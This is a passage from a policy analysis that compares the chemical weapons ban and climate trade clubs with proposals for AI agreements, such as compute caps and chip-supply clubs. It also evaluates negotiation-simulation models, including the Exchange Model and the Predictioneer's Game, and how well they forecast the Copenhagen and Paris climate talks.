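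Russia's case was harder because Russia is stronger. In 2018 attackers used a novichok, one of a family of Soviet-designed nerve agents, against the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England. In 2020 someone poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another novichok. Walker blames Russia for both attacks, and Russia denies it. Western governments expelled more than 150 Russian officials after Salisbury and imposed sanctions. In 2019 members added novichoks to Schedule 1, with Russia's agreement. The Trench's notes on the 2021 members' meeting, *OPCW*, record a joint statement on the Navalny case by 55 states, fewer than a third of the membership. Russia lost its council seat in an election in 2023.

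The OPCW could not punish Russia. Its *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) shows that members were still arguing in November 2025 about the organisation's role in identifying perpetrators. A few grams of nerve agent are enough for an assassination, so a challenge inspection would probably have found nothing.

### Did the ban succeed because gas was of little use?

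Sceptics say the great powers gave up chemical weapons because they hardly needed them. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from CNAS, a Washington defence research group, weighs a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness and treats military value as the most important factor. States have kept nuclear weapons because they are uniquely effective, even though they are more horrible than gas.

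There is good evidence for this view. Rich armies have masks and protective suits, and the strongest states have nuclear weapons to deter attack. The US Congress ordered the army to destroy its ageing chemical stockpile in 1985, long before the treaty, so part of the disarmament credited to the treaty was already planned.

However, the same American law provided for new "binary" shells, which mix two less dangerous chemicals in flight, and a factory began making them in December 1987. The United States would not have bought them if it had thought gas useless. Their value fell when the Soviet threat receded, and the treaty became possible within about five years. A forecaster in 1987 who assumed that their military value would not change would have called a ban very unlikely.

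The value of chemical weapons also depends on whether the enemy can retaliate in kind. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, Japan in China, Iraq against Iran and Assad against his own people, and none of the victims could reply in kind. In the Second World War, Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked but did not use them on the battlefield, at least partly for fear of reprisals. This pattern is evidence against the view that moral revulsion prevented use, because revulsion should protect the weak as well as the strong. It also suggests that the strongest states gained from the ban, because they gave up a weapon they could do without and took it away from weaker opponents who might have needed it, much as Egypt complained.

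The reply is that an ancient norm against poison has restrained states that would have benefited from gas. CNAS argues that far more armies would use gas if military value were all that counted. Even the threat of it forces enemy soldiers into masks that make it hard to see, breathe and shoot. Since 1997, members of the ban have also renounced retaliating with chemical weapons, yet battlefield use has still been rare. Syria and Russia denied using chemical weapons instead of claiming a right to them, though denials are easy to make.

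Biological weapons had little military value and provoked strong revulsion, but this was not enough to make every state comply with the 1972 convention banning them. The convention has no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme until defectors exposed it.

The objection is mostly right about the leading states. The norm seems to have been decisive where gas was only moderately useful, and it failed where a government thought its survival depended on gas. Nuclear weapons show the limits of a norm. No state has used one in war since 1945, but none of the five recognised nuclear powers has given them up.

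### What follows for AI

Washington and Beijing expect so much from advanced AI that its value to them is much closer to that of nuclear weapons than to that of gas. CNAS considers a ban on all military AI infeasible but thinks that states could prohibit particular uses. The history of both weapons also suggests that an equal ban on a use leaders don't want anyway, such as letting a machine decide to launch a nuclear weapon, is far more likely than an equal ban on building the most capable systems. In November, Bessent announced a promise of the first kind, to keep humans involved in military decisions.

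The value of frontier AI could fall, as the value of gas did. Gas could blow back on the troops who used it, and a general gains little from a weapon he cannot control. If both governments came to believe that systems beyond some level would escape their makers' control, owning one would look much less attractive. Forecasters should watch for this change in belief, which would have to happen in both governments, because it could make a ban possible sooner than the present value of AI suggests.

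Chemical companies lobbied for the ban to protect 1% of their exports, and it required little of them beyond paperwork and occasional inspections. The largest AI companies would probably oppose a cap on training, because it would restrict their main product. They might well support a ban on narrow misuse, which would not affect their business.

The chemical treaty defines weapons by their purpose, an approach that would also only partly work for AI. It would cover a government that used AI to design a pathogen, but not a laboratory that accidentally built a dangerous system while trying to make a useful one.

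Some of the treaty's provisions are worth copying in an AI agreement. The treaty reserves 16 of the 41 council seats, as a rule, for the states with the biggest chemical industries in their regions, and an AI body could reserve seats in the same way for the states with the most compute. Members can also change the technical annexes without ratifying a new treaty. An unopposed change takes about a year, which is much faster than a treaty amendment but slow for AI. Inspections would have to change the most, because deterring secret training required at least a 5% chance of discovery each month in the earlier calculation, and an ordinary American chemical plant may face about a 1% chance of a visit each year.

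## Small clubs of leading states

The United States and the Soviet Union promised each other deep cuts in their chemical weapons before other states had to promise anything. Several proposals for AI would begin similarly, with a minilateral agreement negotiated by only the few states that matter most. Other states would join later.

Agreement is easier among fewer states. Suppose each government has a 99% chance of accepting a given text, independently of the others. Two governments will both accept it 98% of the time, but all 193 UN members will accept it only 14% of the time. In practice, governments influence each other and negotiators can win over some objectors with concessions, but talks that require consensus do fail over single disputes. At the November 2026 climate talks, the EU insisted that the closing text mention a transition away from fossil fuels, other states refused, and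 the whole text collapsed, according to Chatterjee and Kung (2026), *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*. An AI agreement between the United States and China would need only two signatures to cover 85–90% of the world's compute.

A small coalition can overcome free-riding and give other states a reason to join by becoming a club, a group that keeps some benefits for its members or penalizes outsiders. Members of an AI club could withhold chips or access to models from outsiders, but not the main benefit of their restraint, because a lower risk of catastrophe protects everyone.

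### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a club whose members would each put a minimum price on carbon dioxide emissions and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from nonmembers. The tariff is meant to make staying out expensive, so it need not match the carbon emitted in making any particular shipment of goods.

Most penalties also hurt the country that imposes them, but a small tariff can leave a large economy better off. Foreign sellers lower their prices to keep their customers, so they bear part of the burden. Members therefore have a reason to carry out a threat to impose tariffs.

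Nordhaus's example for the United States assumes a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a 4% tariff, and a club that already includes every other high-income country. The figures are in billions of 2011 dollars a year.

| | United States joins | United States stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Climate damage avoided | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| Total without tariffs | −1.2 | 7.0 |
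| Effect of the 4% tariff | 36.7 | −15.6 |
| Total with tariffs | 35.5 | −8.6 |

In Nordhaus's example, the United States does better by free-riding if the club imposes no tariffs on outsiders. With tariffs, it gains $44.1 billion by joining, but $36.7 billion of that comes from taxing the countries still outside and would disappear once they joined. The remaining gain would be $7.4 billion, the difference between −$1.2 billion inside the club and −$8.6 billion outside it. Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, so most of the incentive depends on their accepting the tariffs.

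He then simulated 15 regions at four carbon prices and 11 tariff rates, from zero to 10%. With no tariff, no region joined at any price. The table shows the tariff at which the club achieved all or nearly all of the possible gains.

| Carbon price per tonne | Emissions cut if every region joins | Tariff needed |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | 3% |
| $25 | 18% | 3% |
| $50 | 36% | 5% |
| $100 | 72% | Not reached, even at 10% |

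At a target carbon price of $100, most regions would rather pay the tariff than cut emissions that deeply. Their absence also weakens the penalty, as it would have weakened Montreal's trade ban. At some tariff rates, a $100 target produced a lower average carbon price than a $50 target.

Regions with carbon-intensive economies were the most reluctant to join. Across all combinations with a tariff, Canada joined in 88% of cases, the United States in 70%, China in 63%, India in 53% and South Africa in 45%.

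Nordhaus deliberately left side payments out of the model. Suppose three regions can share a gain of 300 and a majority decides how. If each gets 100, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and the third can tempt one of them away with a better offer. A majority can overturn any division in this way. A uniform tariff leaves less to bargain over. AI clubs that reward members with chips would face this problem, since members would have to decide how many each gets.

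### Founding members and retaliation

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, dropped the assumption that outsiders accept the penalty. Their trade model divides the world into 13 large countries, the EU and five groups of smaller countries. Founding members commit first, and the others decide whether to join. Members trade freely with each other and set the tariffs and export subsidies on trade with outsiders that benefit members most. Outsiders retaliate in kind.

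For each set of founders, the model finds the highest carbon price that every country will accept.

| Founding members | Highest price per tonne | Cut in global emissions |
|---|---|---|
| EU | $36 | 13.4% |
| EU and United States | $53 | 18.6% |
| EU, United States and China | $89 | 28.0% |

The ideal carbon price would cut emissions by 41%, so the largest group of founders achieves about two-thirds of that cut. Adding China raises the acceptable price by $36, twice as much as adding the United States does. When only the EU and the United States start the club, Brazil, Canada, South Korea and Turkey are among the first to join because they trade heavily with the founders. China joins in the fifth round, and Australia and India in the sixth.

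The results are encouraging, but they assume that the founders stay committed. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour check that each founder ends up better off than it is today, but not that it couldn't do even better by leaving. Their model also lets outsiders retaliate only through trade taxes, while real governments have other options, such as export controls. In October 2025 China announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers of chips, cars and weapons need, and suspended them within weeks as part of a trade truce with Washington.

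The same model predicts that taxes on the carbon content of imports, used without a club, would cut global emissions by only 1.3%, or 3.4% of the further cut possible with full cooperation. These taxes miss much of the world's carbon because it comes from activities that aren't traded across borders, such as local transport. A foreign firm also gains nothing by getting cleaner if the tax depends on its country's average carbon content.

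### Europe's carbon border charge

The EU launched such a tax, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, in 2023 and began phasing in the charge itself in 2026. Importers pay the EU's carbon price on iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity, minus any carbon price already paid where the goods were made. A government that taxes its own steelmakers' emissions therefore collects money that would otherwise go to the EU, which gives it some of the incentive to price carbon that a club would.

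*Carbon pricing beyond borders* (2026), a working paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, looked for this effect in 163 countries between 2014 and 2025. Countries that sold more of the affected goods to the EU became more likely to announce carbon pricing after the European Commission previewed the charge in 2019. Each additional percentage point of exposure raised the probability of adopting carbon pricing by about 2%. A researcher quoted by Daily Sabah pointed to China, which expanded its scheme, and Turkey, which launched one after years of preparation. These results are better than the trade model would suggest, although an announced carbon price may be very low.

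The effect was concentrated in high-income and upper-middle-income countries. Poorer governments often lack the institutions to run a carbon market, so their exporters cannot avoid the charge. Firms that cannot get their emissions verified pay based on default values. For Indian hot-rolled steel, the default was more than four tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, which implied an extra cost of over €200 a tonne, according to Argus' *EU deal holds limited benefits for Indian steel market* (2026).

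India and South Africa have repeatedly condemned the EU's carbon border charge as unilateral (Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report, *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)*, 2026). In August, environment ministers from the BRICS group of emerging economies rejected such charges as trade barriers (Choubey, *BRICS Ministers reject carbon border adjustment mechanisms as trade barriers*, 2026). In September, the World Trade Organization set up a panel to hear Russia's complaint against the EU, which Garg (2026), in *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO*, dates to May 2025. WTO rules require members to treat all their trading partners equally. Nordhaus's uniform tariff would break those rules more plainly than the EU's charge does, and he wanted governments to amend them first to allow the penalty and forbid retaliation.

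India has not yet retaliated with a tariff of its own, but it has prepared for a dispute. Its January 2026 trade deal with the EU contains no exemption from the EU's carbon border charge (CBAM). The deal does promise India any CBAM concession the EU gives to others, and it provides for a "rebalancing" of rights if the charge cancels out what Indian firms gain from the deal, according to ThePrint's *CBAM concessions if given by EU to others will also apply* (2026). In November, Euronews' *Europe's climate tax risks opening a new trade war with India* (2026) warned that the charge could lead to a trade war.

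The EU is now revising the charge to cover more products and to limit exemptions through trade deals. Moreschi and Medinilla, in *CBAM turns inward*, think the competitiveness of European industry is driving the revision. Any club that penalises outsiders can start to serve its members' industries in this way, because firms inside it profit from the penalty. A chip ban that members justified by safety would draw the same suspicion, especially if the members' own AI companies kept growing while it was in force.

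### A club with the United States and China at its core

The most detailed proposal for an AI club comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose researchers think that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft treaty that would halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades.

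The draft sorts training runs by the number of operations they use:

- above 10^24, nobody may carry them out
- between 10^22 and 10^24, they need approval and monitoring
- below 10^22, they are free of controls

The ceiling on training compute is so low that a cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% efficiency would reach it in about seven hours. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that much compute to train. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones at that scale.

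The draft would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% efficiency they would reach the lower threshold in 18 days and the ceiling in about five years, so small hidden clusters would pose only a small threat. Better training methods would make these clusters more dangerous, so the draft also bans research that would advance general AI systems or undermine verification. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that banning research is normally a bad idea.

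An Executive Council would run the agreement, with only the United States and China on it at first. Other states with power over AI development might join it, but a small council could change the rules faster. Most countries would join the agreement without a council seat. The founders would attract them with security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and would pressure those that refused with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, sanctions and visa bans. If a state still tried to build superintelligence, members could take other steps to disrupt the work.

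Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause without enforcement elsewhere would gain perhaps a couple of years before another country caught up. On these estimates, the club would have about two years to bring in or restrain everyone else, much less time than the ozone and nuclear treaties took to sign up most of their members.

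The United States and China could not enforce a chip ban without Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, the main suppliers. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) avoids this problem by making every country that hosts advanced chip manufacturing a founding member, alongside the United States and China. Members would deny high-end chips to outsiders and give each other technical support. Either version would need a special status for Taiwan.

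### Could outsiders manage without the club's chips?

A country starting from nothing could not build its own advanced chips quickly. Scher and colleagues think that if governments dismantled the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, it might take a country a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. Their draft agreement leaves the chips in place so that people can keep using AI.

The chips that outsiders already own are the bigger problem. Countries other than the United States and China hold at least 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and a country with only 20,000 could reach the draft's ceiling in 35 hours. Refusing to sell it more chips would keep it from matching further advances at the frontier, but the agreement is supposed to stop those advances. Denying chips is therefore a weak penalty in the agreements that require the most restraint. It would have to be combined with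 inspections of existing chips, which outsiders have not agreed to.

A chip ban also loses force over time because it gives outsiders a reason to make their own chips, while a tariff hurts as much in its tenth year as in its first, provided trade continues. The ban costs members little only while chips are scarce enough that other buyers take the ones outsiders would have bought.

The United States and China could also use tariffs as a penalty. They accounted for 38% of world output in Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's 2014 data, so a tariff that both imposed would hurt almost any country. Nordhaus's simulations suggest that a modest tariff would be enough to win over states that have little AI to give up. It would do much less to sway a government that thought superintelligence was within reach.

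### Clubs that leave out one or both leaders

Some campaigners want middle powers to form a club and press the United States and China to stop. The club would need the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, because the other middle powers have little to withhold except access to their markets. These four could cut off most of the world's supply of new AI chips. But the United States and China already own most of the chips in use, so the cutoff would take a year or more to hurt them, and announcing it in advance would set off a rush to buy.

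If a club of middle powers cut off chip supplies, the United States could replace them sooner than China could. TSMC has factories in Arizona, the American firm Micron makes high-bandwidth memory, and ASML's most advanced machines depend on a light source made in California. Washington could also retaliate. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on American military protection, which few of their leaders would risk for an AI agreement. The club might still be useful as a bargaining bloc that demanded a say in a US–China agreement, since its members could make enforcement easier or harder.

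The existing supply-chain groupings instead work with one leader against the other. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan joined the United States in restricting sales of advanced chipmaking machines to China. In December 2025 Washington launched Pax Silica, a declaration on secure supply chains for AI that Japan and South Korea signed. The United States extended the same policy alone with its November 2026 rule on renting chips remotely. Huawei's low output of AI chips suggests that these groupings penalise an outsider effectively. But they ask members to restrain their exports rather than their AI, and China cannot end the penalty by accepting a limit on training.

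*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement whose members could not use their most advanced chips for excessively risky training runs. The agreement would first register each advanced chip with a unique identity, then track who holds it, and later add safeguards to the hardware. The paper also discusses a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies to develop frontier AI. If both were pursued at once, China would be asked to accept limits while a rival alliance kept developing frontier AI.

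| Club | Indispensable members | What outsiders lose | Could outsiders make their own chips in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China core | United States, China, and in practice the four chip suppliers | Chips, machines, access to AI, perhaps trade | No, but the chips they already own might be enough |
| Middle powers | Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan | New chips, machines and memory | The United States probably could within several years; China would take longer |
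| US-led suppliers | United States and the four chip suppliers | Advanced chips and machines | China could in part, at far lower volume |

### Objections and replies

A club that leaves out China or the United States might speed up the AI race. If its members hold back, the excluded country can overtake them. If they don't, the club becomes one side in the race, and its chip controls give the other side a reason to hurry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for taking that risk in an October 2024 essay. He argued that a coalition of democracies should secure the chip supply chain, deny adversaries access to it, and share the benefits of AI with a widening group of countries that supported the coalition. Rivals facing a stronger coalition might eventually accept the same offer and stop competing.

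The argument depends on the size of the lead, because a coalition can slow down safely only for as long as its rival needs to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that this would take about six months. The argument also assumes that the rival will give up instead of trying harder, but a state with China's money and engineers has little reason to give up. Controls may well lengthen the American lead, since China is short of chips, but the American government has not said that it would use a longer lead to slow down.

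A club that includes both leaders avoids that problem, but its members would have to stop states that refused to join. The last resort in the institute's draft is to disrupt those states' AI projects by whatever means members have. Russia, India and Pakistan have nuclear weapons, and an attack on their data centres could start a war. Scher and colleagues reply that other countries have intervened before to stop violations of arms-control agreements, and that one state building superintelligence would endanger everyone. They expect few such cases, because most governments would join once they understood the risk. Their argument depends mostly on that expectation. A government that thought the danger was exaggerated would see the disruption as an attack on its economy by two countries that wanted to keep their lead. Joint action by Washington and Beijing would at least leave such a state without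 a powerful protector like the one Syria had in Russia.

Excluded states would also question two governments' right to decide. India and South Africa have made that complaint about the EU's charge, which covers only a few industrial goods, while an AI council would limit research and computing everywhere. Scher and colleagues answer that the agreement aims for worldwide membership and that its council reflects where power lies. They also say the likely alternative is that between one and ten people in a private company might end up controlling a superintelligence. This is a fair point about concentrated power, but governments in Africa or Latin America could accept it and still want seats.

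The founders could reduce the resentment by limiting whom they penalise. Nordhaus would exempt the poorest countries from his club's obligations until their incomes rose. An AI club could go further and exempt from penalties any state with too little compute to train a dangerous model, while still offering it access. This would exempt most UN members, leaving perhaps a few dozen countries with large data centres subject to penalties. Those countries are also the best able to retaliate.

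## Models that simulate negotiations, and why they strain with many unequal states

Coalition theory predicts how many states will join an agreement but little about what the agreement will require of them. Simulation models of negotiation predict those terms. An analyst estimates what each party wants and how hard it will push, and the model computes the compromise. Political scientists developed these models for small groups, such as the governments of the European Community or the politicians competing for power in one country. Some have since used them on talks among nearly 200 states.

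### Four numbers for each party

The analyst begins by choosing an issue and drawing a scale from 0 to 100, on which each point stands for a possible outcome. Each party then gets up to four scores, which two political scientists, Sprinz and Bueno de Mesquita (2015), in *Predicting Paris*, define roughly as follows:

- position: the outcome the party currently argues for, which may differ from what it would accept
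- influence: how much it could sway the others if everyone tried as hard as they could, with the most influential party at 100
- salience: how much it cares about this issue relative to others, so that a party at 90 would drop almost anything to deal with it and a party at 10 rarely pays attention
- flexibility: how far it would move to get a deal, so that a party at 20 listens only to proposals within 20 points of its position

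The simplest forecast ignores flexibility. It multiplies each party's influence by its salience to get a weight, then takes the weighted average of the positions:

forecast = sum of (influence × salience × position) / sum of (influence × salience)

Suppose five parties are negotiating over AI training, and a scale from 0 to 100 ranks the possible outcomes by strictness. A score of 0 means no commitment, 20 means voluntary reporting of large training runs, 40 means a binding duty to report them, 60 means a cap on training with each government checking its own compliance, 80 means the same cap checked by foreign inspectors, and 100 means a ban on training more capable models. All the scores in the table are invented.

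| Party | Position | Influence | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10 | 100 | 80 | 8,000 |
| China | 40 | 80 | 50 | 4,000 |
| European Union | 70 | 50 | 60 | 3,000 |
| Japan and South Korea | 55 | 40 | 50 | 2,000 |
| Developing countries | 80 | 60 | 50 | 3,000 |

The weights add up to 20,000 and the weighted positions to 800,000, so the forecast is 40, which corresponds to a binding duty to report training runs with no cap on them.

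Even large errors in the inputs change this forecast fairly little. If the developing countries' influence were 30 or 90 instead of 60, the forecast would be about 37 or 43. If China's real position were 20 or 80, it would be 36 or 48. An average of many positions tends to fall near the middle of the scale, so it is unlikely to be far wrong but also not very informative.

### Trading concessions: the Exchange Model

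Governments usually negotiate over several issues at once and give way on one to gain on another. The Exchange Model, which the Dutch sociologist Frans Stokman developed with Reinier van Oosten, simulates these trades. It starts with the weighted average of the parties' positions on each issue. Sprinz, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues explain in *Predicting Paris* (2016) that this average approximates a standard game theory prediction of how bargainers settle a single issue. The model then searches for pairs of parties that could both gain by trading concessions.

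Two parties can make a trade only if they are on opposite sides of the expected outcome on two issues and each cares relatively more about a different issue. Suppose the United States and China have equal influence and are bargaining over chip export controls and access for inspectors, with positions on each issue scored from 0 to 100. The United States wants no easing of the controls (0) and full access (100), while China wants full easing (100) and no access (0).

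| Issue | American salience | Chinese salience | Expected outcome before the trade | After the trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easing of chip controls | 40 | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| Access for inspectors | 60 | 40 | 60 | 80 |

In the trade, each side moves halfway towards the other on the issue it cares about less. The United States loses 20 points on chips, which count for 40 each, and gains 20 on inspectors, which count for 60 each. Its net gain is 400, and so is China's. The model only allows trades that give both partners the same gain, so it can rank the trades and carry out those with the largest gains first. The new positions feed into the next round, and after ten rounds the parties have usually either converged or stopped moving.

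Each trade also affects parties outside it. A third state that wanted tight chip controls and no inspectors would lose on both issues. If an important party accumulates such losses, the modellers take this as a warning that it may oppose the final text.

The Exchange Model assumes that all parties know each other's positions, salience and influence, and that trades are binding. In the example, China might accept the chips and then lock out US inspectors, but the model has no step at which China could break the deal.

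### Threats: the Predictioneer's Game

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, who teaches at New York University and also sells forecasts to governments and companies, built a model in which parties can threaten each other. His Predictioneer's Game treats each issue separately and has no trades across issues. With N parties it solves N(N − 1) two-party games in every round, one for each ordered pair, since either member of a pair might move first. In each game:

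1. A decides whether to propose that B change its position.
2. B accepts or makes a counter-proposal.
3. A offers a compromise or tries to coerce B.
4. If A offers a compromise, B accepts it or tries to coerce A.
5. Whoever faces coercion gives in or retaliates, which costs both sides something.

No party knows whether another prefers coercion to compromise, or whether it would retaliate or give in to a threat. The model sets each of these probabilities at 50% and updates them by Bayes' rule as the parties act. Suppose Washington would gain 10 if Beijing gave in to a threat, lose 10 if Beijing retaliated, and gain 2 from a compromise. At even odds of retaliation, the threat is worth nothing on average, so Washington compromises. It makes the threat only if it puts the chance of retaliation below 40%. China's rare-earth controls of October 2025 presumably raised Washington's estimate of that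 chance.

After each round, every party moves to the weighted average of the credible proposals it received. A proposal is credible if it falls within the party's flexibility or if the party would give in to coercion. The game ends when the average party expects to do worse by continuing. In the AI example, an American government at 10 with a flexibility of 20 would ignore any proposal above 30 unless somebody could coerce it, and few governments could.

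Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, acknowledges that he chose some of the rules himself, including those that end the game and set the cost of a threat. He left it to others to find out how much the forecasts depend on those choices.

### The Copenhagen forecasts

Both modellers became known outside political science for forecasting the Copenhagen climate conference of December 2009. Grist's *The computer has spoken* (2009) reported in August that Bueno de Mesquita expected the talks to fail, and he repeated the forecast in *Foreign Policy* in October. Pashley's *'Predictioneers' forecast Paris climate talks outcome with game theory* reports that Stokman expected a weak, voluntary agreement that slightly deepened the Kyoto pledges and set up a limited adaptation fund. The Exchange Model had also predicted that two disputes would block a more comprehensive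 agreement, one over whether to extend the Kyoto Protocol and the other over whether developing countries would have to make cuts that others could verify.

Stokman's forecast is the more impressive of the two because it specified what the governments would fail to agree on. A forecast of failure alone is worth less, since anyone who assumed that nearly 200 governments would not reach consensus on a demanding treaty would also have been right.

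Bueno de Mesquita went further a year after the conference, when Scientific American's *Game Theory* reported his view that governments would probably never conclude a major treaty to cut greenhouse gases, and that any such treaty would not work. Governments adopted the Paris Agreement five years later. His argument that universal treaties either require little change or lack credible monitoring and penalties has held up much better.

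### The Paris test

The two modellers then joined a larger team to forecast the Paris conference of 2015. Sprinz and colleagues identified 13 disputed issues, from how much money rich countries should raise to what goal to set for 2100, and drew a scale for each. They reduced the nearly 200 states to 16 parties, among them the United States, China, the EU and the African Group, and estimated positions from 185 documents and interviews with negotiators. In September they also asked 104 climate experts to predict the outcome on each scale, and 38 replied.

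The team published its forecasts before the final talks and scored the agreed text afterwards. The table shows each method's average distance from the outcome, in points on the 100-point scales.

| Method | All 13 issues | The 11 issues with fuller data |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 38 experts | 14.9 | 11.6 |
| Individual experts | 20.8 | 21.5 |
| Exchange Model, trades only between related issues | 18.6 | 17.1 |
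| Exchange Model, trades across all issues | 24.4 | 22.5 |
| Predictioneer's Game | 19.5 | 18.0 |
| Always guessing 50 | 18.8 | 15.9 |

The last row is a calculation from the study's published outcomes, not one of its methods. Guessing 50 every time, which takes no knowledge of climate talks, would have done about as well as the two better models on all 13 issues and better than every model on the set of 11. Only the experts' average beat this guess on both sets.

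There was no evidence from the Paris conference that the models added anything to their inputs. But one conference is not enough to show that the models are useless. Its 13 issues depended on each other, and even the gaps between the experts' average and the models were too small to be statistically significant.

The largest error was on the 2050 goal. The Exchange Model with trades across all issues predicted 69, close to a 70% cut in emissions, but the Paris text scored 10, less than a general statement of intent. China and Brazil had taken no clear position, so the model computed a compromise largely among parties that had. Sprinz and Bueno de Mesquita had seen the problem and left the 2050 and 2100 goals out of the forecasts they published before the conference.

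The forecasts came with 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the outcome about 19 times in 20. Only 3 of the 11 did, one of them exactly at its edge. The intervals come from running the model many times with varied inputs, so they account for errors in the input scores but not in the model itself. The model also forecast that governments would need until 2016 or 2017 to settle how to treat loss and damage from climate change and how to strengthen pledges over time, but they settled both in Paris.

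In *Forecasting the Paris 2015 UNFCCC Negotiations*, Stokman and Thomson (2015) named three issues as serious obstacles to an agreement. They warned that the number would rise to nine if governments negotiated money and long-term goals separately from the rest. Governments did handle money largely on its own and reached an agreement anyway. The version of the model that allowed trades only between related issues came closer to the final text, but it was worse at predicting whether there would be an agreement.

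It is also hard to say what the governments agreed. After the conference, the team asked 12 independent experts to score the text, and the six who replied differed by more than 20 points on eight of the 13 issues. The researchers then scored the text themselves, citing the article behind each score. Two rounds of scoring gave nearly identical results, but the same researchers had made the forecasts. Since the experts disagreed by more than 20 points on most issues, an average error of 15 is not bad, and a difference of one or two points between methods is not meaningful.

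### The claim of 90% accuracy

Sprinz and colleagues write that the Predictioneer's Game and its predecessors have predicted outcomes accurately over 90% of the time. The figure comes mainly from Stanley Feder, who evaluated the older model at the CIA across more than 1,700 cases. Bueno de Mesquita concedes that what counted as accurate is less clear than he would like. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, pointed out in 2002 that the government analysts who supplied the inputs were also right about 90% of the time. Bueno de Mesquita replied that the model was exactly right in about 60% of cases and the analysts half as often, and that when the two disagreed the model was right.

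A loose definition of accuracy can make almost any method look good. If any forecast within 30 points of the outcome counts as accurate, always guessing 50 was accurate on 12 of the 13 Paris issues (92%), while The Predictioneer's Game was accurate on 11.

Outcomes that anyone can check are more useful than classified ones. In 2006, Robert Thomson and colleagues published a large set of European Union decisions, with positions and salience for each government, and tested several models on it. Christopher Achen, a member of that project, found that the plain weighted average did at least as well as any of the complex models. Bueno de Mesquita later ran his new model on the same data. The table gives the average errors he reported when every government was given equal influence.

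| Method | 9 issues with flexibility scores | 162 issues without them |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 21.5 | 30.2 |
| Predictioneer's Game | 8.9 | 22.8 |
| Weighted average | 11.8 | 22.5 |

On the larger set, the new model was no better than the average. Gerald Schneider and colleagues reduced the error to 19.5 with a different bargaining formula. Bueno de Mesquita argues that the test was unfair to his model because EU governments bargain constantly and seldom use threats. On 37 issues where they had no existing policy to fall back on, which he considers more competitive, his model's average error was 16.9, compared with 19.4 for the weighted average. Talks between the United States and China look more like those issues than like ordinary EU business, so this is the best argument for using the model to forecast AI agreements.

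When Bueno de Mesquita replaced the real flexibility scores with 50 for every government, his model's error on the nine issues rose from 8.9 to 22.2, almost twice the error of the simple average. Nine issues are too few to prove much, but they suggest that the model can be quite accurate when the analyst knows how flexible each government is. A forecaster of an AI agreement would mostly be guessing at this.

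Outsiders have also had trouble checking how the older model works. *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, by Scholz, Calbert and Smith, reconstructs it from his publications, because his former firm owned the code and he could not release it. In one of his published examples, ten European governments disagreed about when emission standards should apply to medium-sized cars, with positions ranging from 4 to 10 years. Bueno de Mesquita reported a forecast of 8.35 years, or 9.05 if the talks dragged on, and the governments settled on 8.83. The weighted average of the same inputs is 7.4 years, so the model's forecasts were closer to the outcome here.

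The rebuilt version gave 8.4 years after the first round, 9.9 after each of the next four, 7.4 after the sixth and 9.6 after the eighth, so the forecast depended on when the analyst stopped. Lowering one arbitrary setting, the chance that an unchallenged party stays where it is, from 1 to 0.5 considerably changed some of the expected relations between governments. The researchers could not reproduce another published example at all. They may have misread the method, and they did not test the newer Predictioneer's Game.

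The older model also uses a weighted median, the position with half the total weight on either side, and this median can jump when an input changes slightly. In the car example, the initial median is 7 years, but it becomes 10 if an analyst raises Britain's salience from 90 to 100.

Some of Bueno de Mesquita's forecasts have come true. Scholz and colleagues cite his 1984 prediction that Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani would dominate Iranian politics, with a slight advantage to Khamenei. Five years later Khamenei became Supreme Leader and Rafsanjani became president. However, a contest among a few politicians in one country is much closer to what the model was built for than a UN conference is.

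### From 16 parties to 195

With 16 parties, the Predictioneer's Game has to solve 240 two-party games in each round. With 195, it would have to solve 37,830. A computer can do that, but somebody would have to supply the scores. For 13 issues, the model needs 640 scores for 16 parties and 7,800 for 195. Many of the 7,800 would be for governments that have never said anything about the issue being scored.

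Modelling negotiations as pairs of states also leaves out larger groups. Among 195 states there are about 1.2 million groups of three, and the number of possible coalitions has 59 digits. Bueno de Mesquita says modelling all the larger groups at once is practically impossible, so in his model each pair takes account of how the others are likely to react. But an agreement depends on what groups do, such as whether the other nine members of a ten-state pact carry on after one leaves.

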